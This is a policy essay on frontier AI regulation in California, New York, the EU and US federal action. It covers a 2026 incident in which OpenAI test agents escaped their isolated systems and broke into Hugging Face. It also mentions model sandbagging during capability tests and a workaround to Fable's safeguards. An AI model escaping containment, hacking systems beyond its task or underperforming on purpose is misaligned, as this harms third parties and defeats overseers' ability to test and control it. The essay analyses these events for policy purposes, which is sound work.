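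New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It originally banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it.

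The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, removed the ban and aligned most of the act with SB 53. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the limit for repeat violations dropped to $3 million, a tenth of what it had been, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply.

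| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also require annual revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Over 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision |
| **Main duties** | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, yearly audits | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments | Similar to SB 53 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft |
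| **Power to stop a release** | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No, unless the developer's own framework forbids it | No, with the same exception | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
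| **Status in December 2026** | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which such a company takes in every 26 minutes. SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent danger, but for a model that took $500 million of computing to train, they would have been up to $50 million for a first violation.

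The European code also asks developers for more useful incident reports, including one within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name, raises doubts about whether the AI Act can keep up with the growing gap between what models can do and what safeguards can prevent.

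Every law in the table uses computing power to decide which models to cover. Casper and colleagues defend this approach for process rules, because including a harmless model only creates some extra paperwork, while leaving out a dangerous one could be far worse. Winter and Bullock argue that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model, a figure that excludes earlier experiments and later training. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update the definition as technology changes. SB 53 only partly does this, since a state department must recommend changes every year but only the legislature can adopt them.

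### Disclosure and incident reports

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it will measure dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. If a critical safety incident occurs, it must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office reviews the reports and, from 2027, will publish an anonymised summary every year. The public can't obtain the individual reports, though the state may pass them to legislators or the federal government.

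This system places little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock discuss a similar federal rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

The reports are useful only if developers write down what they find. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that companies should not record dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A legal duty to keep records takes away the option of leaving dangers unrecorded. Courts could also compare one developer's records with those of its competitors to identify a careless company. Under SB 1047, courts would have had to consider a similar comparison, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

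Small penalties weaken the duty too. If a developer expects an honest report to cost it $50 million in sales, a $1 million fine is not enough reason to send one, even if the state is certain to find out. Fear of a scandal might be a better reason, especially if employees can expose a cover-up. But SB 53's new whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

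### From a measurement to a consequence

A government can say in advance what evidence would lead it to restrict AI models, instead of restricting them now. An "if-then" commitment does this by tying a safeguard to a measured capability. Developers already use such commitments voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many with measures that apply only to more capable models.

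SB 53 gives these promises some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer chooses the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A stricter law might set the threshold itself. For example, it could apply to any model that doubles a novice's chance of completing a key step in making a biological weapon. The developer could not release such a model until outside testers had tried and failed to get around its safeguards.

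Testers could measure this by giving people without laboratory training a harmless task that requires similar skills. Half would use only the internet, and half would also use the model. If people normally succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone and 20% of the time with the model as well, the model meets the threshold and the law should apply.

The test could easily miss this. The difference would fall short of ordinary statistical significance about 70% of the time with 50 people in each group, and about 20% of the time with 200. The model might also perform worse in the test than in real use, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. And a model that passes may become more dangerous later, when its developer gives it new tools.

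Measuring a capability doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, so legislators have to decide what follows from an inconclusive result. If safeguards are compulsory only when testers prove the danger, a dangerous model will usually get through after a small trial, whereas requiring them unless testers can rule the danger out will also hold up many harmless models. Several companies voluntarily followed the more cautious rule in 2025, adding safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

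Even a clear result can lead to a dispute. The developer may say that the task was unrealistic, or that a good textbook would have helped the novices just as much, and sometimes it will be right. But if it can sell the model without the safeguards during a six-month dispute, it may have replaced the model by the time anyone decides. The law could instead keep the safeguards compulsory during the dispute and give the regulator 30 days to rule, so that if the test was mistaken, the developer would have to keep unnecessary safeguards for only a month.

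The regulator also needs staff who can understand the test, and they are hard to hire. Winter and Bullock report that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, according to Bullock (2026). Even with enough money and staff, a regulator may lack the political will to hold back a model that its government regards as essential to competing with China.

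These weaknesses compound. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models, 80% of those findings survive a dispute, and the regulator acts on 70% of the surviving findings. A government that relied on the trigger alone would then stop only about 45% of dangerous models, though that is much better than stopping none.

### Standby powers and expiry dates

A standby power lets a regulator act quickly in an emergency without restricting anyone beforehand. The legislature might allow a regulator to suspend a model's release after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties. The regulator would publish its finding and issue the order, which would lapse after 30 days unless a judge approved an extension.

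A government could use such powers for something else, so Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in contract negotiations by abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. They acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. A short list of permitted orders and early review by a judge would reduce the danger of abuse, though the list may not cover the next emergency.

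Expiry dates protect against a different mistake, keeping a bad rule because nobody gets around to repealing it. A legislature might pass a law for five years, order an independent evaluation in the fourth, and let the law end unless legislators vote to renew it. This makes acting on weak evidence less risky, because a mistaken rule expires by default.

An expiry date can also end a good rule. The American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. But Congress repeatedly renewed surveillance powers that it had made temporary in the 2001 Patriot Act. Expiry dates would probably help AI developers, since blocking a renewal is easier than getting a law repealed. An expiry date suits a limit on releasing models better than a duty to report incidents, because incident records become more useful as they accumulate.

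### Building capacity before restricting anything

Winter and Bullock combine several of these ideas in a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now but spend a great deal on building the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock assume that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what dangers it would bring. They also assume that some government oversight will be unavoidable and that building a competent regulator takes years.

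They would start by collecting information. Developers would publish what they can safely reveal and send more sensitive material to a federal agency. Auditors would then check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Meanwhile, the government would expand its own testing, help developers protect their models from theft, and recruit experts, perhaps including a reserve corps drawn from private companies to call on in an emergency. Congress would leave state laws alone until it had decided what should replace them.

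Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on this. They argue that even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify a measure many times over. That follows only if the impact is large. Spending $2 billion for a 5% chance of success breaks even only if success is worth $40 billion. Preparing well for a second industrial revolution could easily be worth that much, but any particular programme still needs an estimate of how much it would help.

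They also consider the objection that a regulator with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. They answer that elected officials should supervise the regulator, and that the powers to collect reports and hire experts are hard to abuse. This is fairly convincing for the measures they propose, but less so for the stricter ones that a better-equipped government might adopt next.

How well the strategy works depends on how much warning governments get. Suppose a prepared government can act in three months and an unprepared one needs two years. If clear evidence arrives a year before a catastrophe, only the prepared government can act in time. With three years' warning, the unprepared government would also have time. With one month's warning, both would be too late, and only a restriction already in force could help. People who expect a dangerous AI to hide its intentions until it is ready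 to act therefore have a good reason to want restrictions sooner.

Winter and Bullock advise people who favor a ban on frontier AI development to support radical optionality anyway, because a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This advice is good only if passing light rules doesn't make stronger ones harder to pass.

### Do light rules lead to stronger ones?

The history of drug regulation suggests they can. The 1938 act gave the FDA reviewers and a legal basis for examining new drugs, and the 1962 amendments built on both. The Montreal Protocol first required countries to halve their CFC production and later to end it. In each case, the early rules created institutions that could carry out stricter rules.

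Something similar may be happening with AI. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes basing a national framework on the states' frontier safety laws and strengthening CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

But a blueprint can also weaken a stricter bill. New York's legislature had passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases and penalties of up to $30 million. The amendments that aligned the act with California's removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Without a milder model to copy, Hochul might have signed the original bill, or she might have vetoed it and left New York with no law.

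A weak federal law could have the same effect on every state at once if it overrode their laws. On a smaller scale, SB 53 overrides any rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that Californian cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025. It lets developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if California finds that standard at least roughly as strict.

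Light rules may also persuade people that the government has dealt with the problem. Newsom warned that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", and a weaker law could do that at least as easily.

The drug and ozone cases are weaker evidence for gradual tightening than they seem. Congress strengthened the drug law only after thalidomide, and governments agreed to end CFC production only after scientists had confirmed that chlorine was destroying the ozone layer. In both cases the early rules made it easier to respond to bad news, but there is little sign that governments would have tightened them without it.

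A light law is more likely to lead to stronger regulation if somebody has the power to tighten it. New York's act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write new rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports, and the legislature would have to pass another law to add any duties. New York's act may therefore be more useful in the long run, although its penalties are almost as small as California's.

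California's annual incident summaries, which begin in 2027, should show whether light rules can at least produce evidence. If the first summary lists very few incidents, legislators won't know whether the models were safe or whether most warning signs didn't count as incidents.

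## A test case: the Hugging Face break-in

Governments heard of a serious incident before California's first summary. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when a large group of AI agents got out of the isolated systems meant to contain them. They broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for help with the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

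The known damage was small. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and entered some of OpenAI's research computers, but did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July that the agents also used four accounts on other online services. Nobody had directed the agents to do any of this, and there are no reports of physical injuries.

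OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, so it is a useful test of whether governments respond to such warnings. But the US government had already restricted two AI models in June, before the break-in, and not everything that followed was a response to the break-in.

### What the US government did in June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that the announcement led to an executive order on AI (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). President Trump planned to sign a broad version on May 21 but postponed it. Mitchell reported that David Sacks and other technology leaders had called Trump before he postponed the signing (*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

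Trump signed a weaker order on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

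Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The directive applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company withdrew both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the department's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find.

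The department relaxed the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In July the administration approved a wider release.

Commentators on the left and right concluded that the programme was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as involuntary licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress called the programme "voluntary" in name only.

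### Why the government acted without a victim

The June controls were a form of regulation before harm, and they took days rather than years. Officials had some evidence of what the models could do, which is easier to act on than a forecast of extinction. Hacking was also a familiar national security problem, and agencies were already responsible for it.

The administration used existing executive powers, which avoided most of the obstacles that stop safety laws. It needed no votes in Congress, and it sent the directive in a confidential letter, so opponents had no draft to lobby against. They had been able to lobby against the May order because they knew it was coming. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that even the June order fits this administration's general preference for broad executive discretion.

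Acting this way left the legal basis in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable receive only its answers, not the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department itself wrote that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

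Government lawyers could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That might justify limiting users who send enormous numbers of questions, but it is a strained reason to cut off every foreign user. The department also cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, but applied its directive to all foreign nationals. A company challenged the directive in court on June 23.

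Secrecy was another drawback. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details.

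Without published rules, nobody can easily check whether officials treat companies alike. This matters because the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Safety may have been the real reason for the directive, but a government that wanted to punish a critic could have used the same powers in the same way.

Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to let the government block dangerous models under clear rules. The Center would make any restriction temporary, require officials to disclose it and let courts review it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the system the government created in June the "worst version" of a licensing regime.

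### From July to December

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. The main political developments since then are:

| Date in 2026 | Development | Does it bind anyone? | Did it begin before the break-in? | Do its authors cite the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research | No | No | Unclear |
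| Early August | The administration finishes its framework for access before release | Officially no | Yes, under the June order | Unclear, because the text is secret |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | It creates no new safety duties | No | Yes |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for the AI industry to slow down | No | No | Unclear |
| By early October | Three Democratic senators try to force a vote on an AI safety board | No | Apparently not | Yes, at least one of them |
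| October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, the companies must respond | Unclear; it began in the summer | It reportedly asks about safety incidents |
| November 9 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | No | No | Unclear |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Not unless a court orders something | No | Yes |
| November 30 | Amodei proposes a law and delays training Anthropic's next model | Only Anthropic, by its own choice | It follows the September call | Amodei says no incident prompted the delay |
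| By December 4 | Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals | No | One existed by August in an earlier form | Unclear |
| December 4 | The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI | Existing EU law does | The law did, the inquiry did not | Yes, according to reports |

The "unclear" entries mostly concern general demands to slow down or supervise AI. People might have made those demands without the break-in, because models were improving quickly and Anthropic had already shown what Mythos could do. The June order had also given officials 60 days to write the framework, so they would have finished it around the start of August anyway.

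The clearest responses were investigations and a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times reported that California accuses OpenAI of having inadequate safeguards that made the attack foreseeable. According to CBS News, the FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission might open formal investigations in December, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems.

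All of these use powers that governments already had. The break-in otherwise led to proposals and promises, and no government is known to have adopted a binding safety rule because of it. The Next Web reported that the Paris Call, a typical promise, commits signers to outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

So the US government took stronger action over a possible way to misuse Anthropic's model than over an actual break-in by OpenAI's model. Favouritism is one possible explanation. Another is that the government had little to withdraw in OpenAI's case, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that the company never planned to release and had already locked away. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

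### Which rules would have covered the break-in?

The agents did their damage during an internal test, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would probably have come too late. The June framework has this weakness. The senators' bill would create a safety board in the Commerce Department and make developers share new models with the government before releasing them. The sharing requirement has the same weakness, because a model could escape during a test before it is shared. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, pointed to agents that were already escaping and causing harm.

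The three proposals that Transformer described in December differ on the same question. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Would these cover an internal test? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Probably only through the regulator's general powers |
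| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | No, if the developer never plans a release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against others | Yes, but most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Amodei's plan | Requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside companies and lets the government block risky training | Yes |

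Evaluators inside OpenAI would have had warning signs to find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. An OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. But the managers who handled a related problem in early July did not know how serious it was.

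Outside evaluators might have missed it too. To catch it, they would have needed access to the right records, enough staff to read them and the authority to stop a test. A narrower rule requiring companies to monitor models' reasoning during tests might have been enough. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company now requires such monitoring when it tests its more capable models with tools. A law could require the same of its competitors, and would burden them much less than a halt.

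California's SB 53 is unlikely to have revealed the early signs, because nobody was hurt. Its regular summaries of risks from internal models are also a poor way to catch something that develops over six weeks.

Amodei also proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people have time to find problems before they spread to later models. He opposes a general pause. Sacks dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, had supported Amodei's call in September.

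Anthropic's delay illustrates why Amodei wants a law. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Research continues during the postponement, and competitors keep working. A rule that applied to all the leading developers could have a larger effect, but they would all have a reason to exploit any gaps in it.

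### Why the break-in was a weak focusing event

Theories of focusing events suggest that the response would be modest. The break-in was sudden and pointed to a larger danger, and investigators traced it to OpenAI's agents within days. People who wanted new laws already had proposals. But the break-in had few of the other features that help a disaster change the law.

The break-in left no injured people to testify to Congress. The main victim was a company, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not campaign for new rules. He thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and later said that existing computer-security laws were probably sufficient (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*). Hugging Face distributes other people's AI models, so it has its own reasons to be wary of AI regulation, whereas the parents of the children poisoned in 1937 had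 no such interest in the drug industry.

The public also learned about the incident in stages, and heard of the missed warnings only on August 26. A company that investigates itself can choose when to publish its findings, although OpenAI brought in METR and other outsiders.

Opponents of new rules held powerful offices. In September, Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, who joined Schatz in seeking a vote, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

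Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, but those emergencies were hurting most voters at the time. A bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled despite support in both parties and an easily recognisable group of victims. So even if the break-in had injured a few people, Congress might still not have passed an AI law.

The break-in may matter more as one of a series. In an interview with Tech Policy Press that July, Vinh Nguyen called it another "bolt of lightning" for computer security. Earlier ones included Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its disclosure that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its models. If Baumgartner and Jones are right that a problem's image can worsen gradually, several such incidents could together change policy even if none does so alone, though it would be hard to tell how much each contributed.

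### Did governments ignore a clear warning?

Many people who worry about AI think so. The newsletter Attack Surface AI called the break-in a "clear warning shot" and part of a trend, because AI was unmistakably at the centre of the break-in. If an accident that kills no one can show that developers sometimes fail to contain their models, governments should use that information. Max Stier, who runs the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, said that political leaders did not seem to understand the crisis and that delay would have very serious consequences.

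Klonick (2026) drew a different lesson from the break-in, arguing in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. OpenAI's later tests give her some support. When the company ran its models with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the systems around them fell more than a hundredfold. On this view, the problem was that OpenAI had left off precautions it already had.

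That would make the break-in less frightening, but it would strengthen the case for a basic rule, because if a leading developer can neglect precautions it uses in its own products, others can too. The result is less reassuring than it seems, since OpenAI measured it after the event and more capable agents might get around the same precautions.

CEPA, a think tank, warned Washington and Brussels against rushing into new laws. It pointed out that Hugging Face first turned to a commercial AI model for help, but the model's safeguards hindered the work, so staff used an open Chinese model instead. This is a good reason to give defenders access to capable models, but a weaker one to oppose rules for how companies run internal tests, because those rules would not have restricted which models Hugging Face could use.

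It is also too early to conclude that governments ignored the warning. Congress took 17 months to pass an oil-spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* accident. By December 5, fewer than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and an election had taken up much of that time.

Suppose somebody thought in July that the break-in had a 50% chance of leading to a federal law, and that half of such laws would pass within five months. After five months without one, they should lower their estimate only to 33%. Someone who began at 10% should lower it to about 5%. Their estimates therefore still depend more on their earlier views of Congress than on the lack of a law so far. Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and members of the new Congress will have to reintroduce them. Whether they do so, and whether more Republicans sign on, will be better evidence.

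### Can existing law deal with it?

The US may not need a new law, because prosecutors, regulators and courts can already punish companies whose agents do harm. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. California and the FTC also acted without waiting for Congress.

However, hacking laws may not fit this case. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that they assume a human intended the break-in. They easily cover a criminal who tells an agent to rob a bank. But OpenAI told its agents to solve a test, and the agents attacked another company without being told to. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI knew its models might do this, but knowing about a risk is different from intending the result.

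In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reported that lawmakers and experts were debating whether to rely on hacking law, FTC rules or new legislation, and that existing law may offer no clear answer. Legal scholars discussed the government's role at a Harvard forum that autumn, which Harvard Law Today covered in *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts internal tests outside the AI Act, The Next Web reported.

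California partly avoids the problem of intent by arguing in its suit that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI's own account could help the state, since the company admitted that a team saw warning signs in May. If California wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to supervise their tests. They may also have a reason to publish less about what goes wrong, unless a law requires them to report it.

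A victory for California would show that liability can work for an incident of this size, but not that it can work for a catastrophe. In this case, OpenAI can afford to compensate Hugging Face, and investigators could trace the damage to OpenAI's agents.
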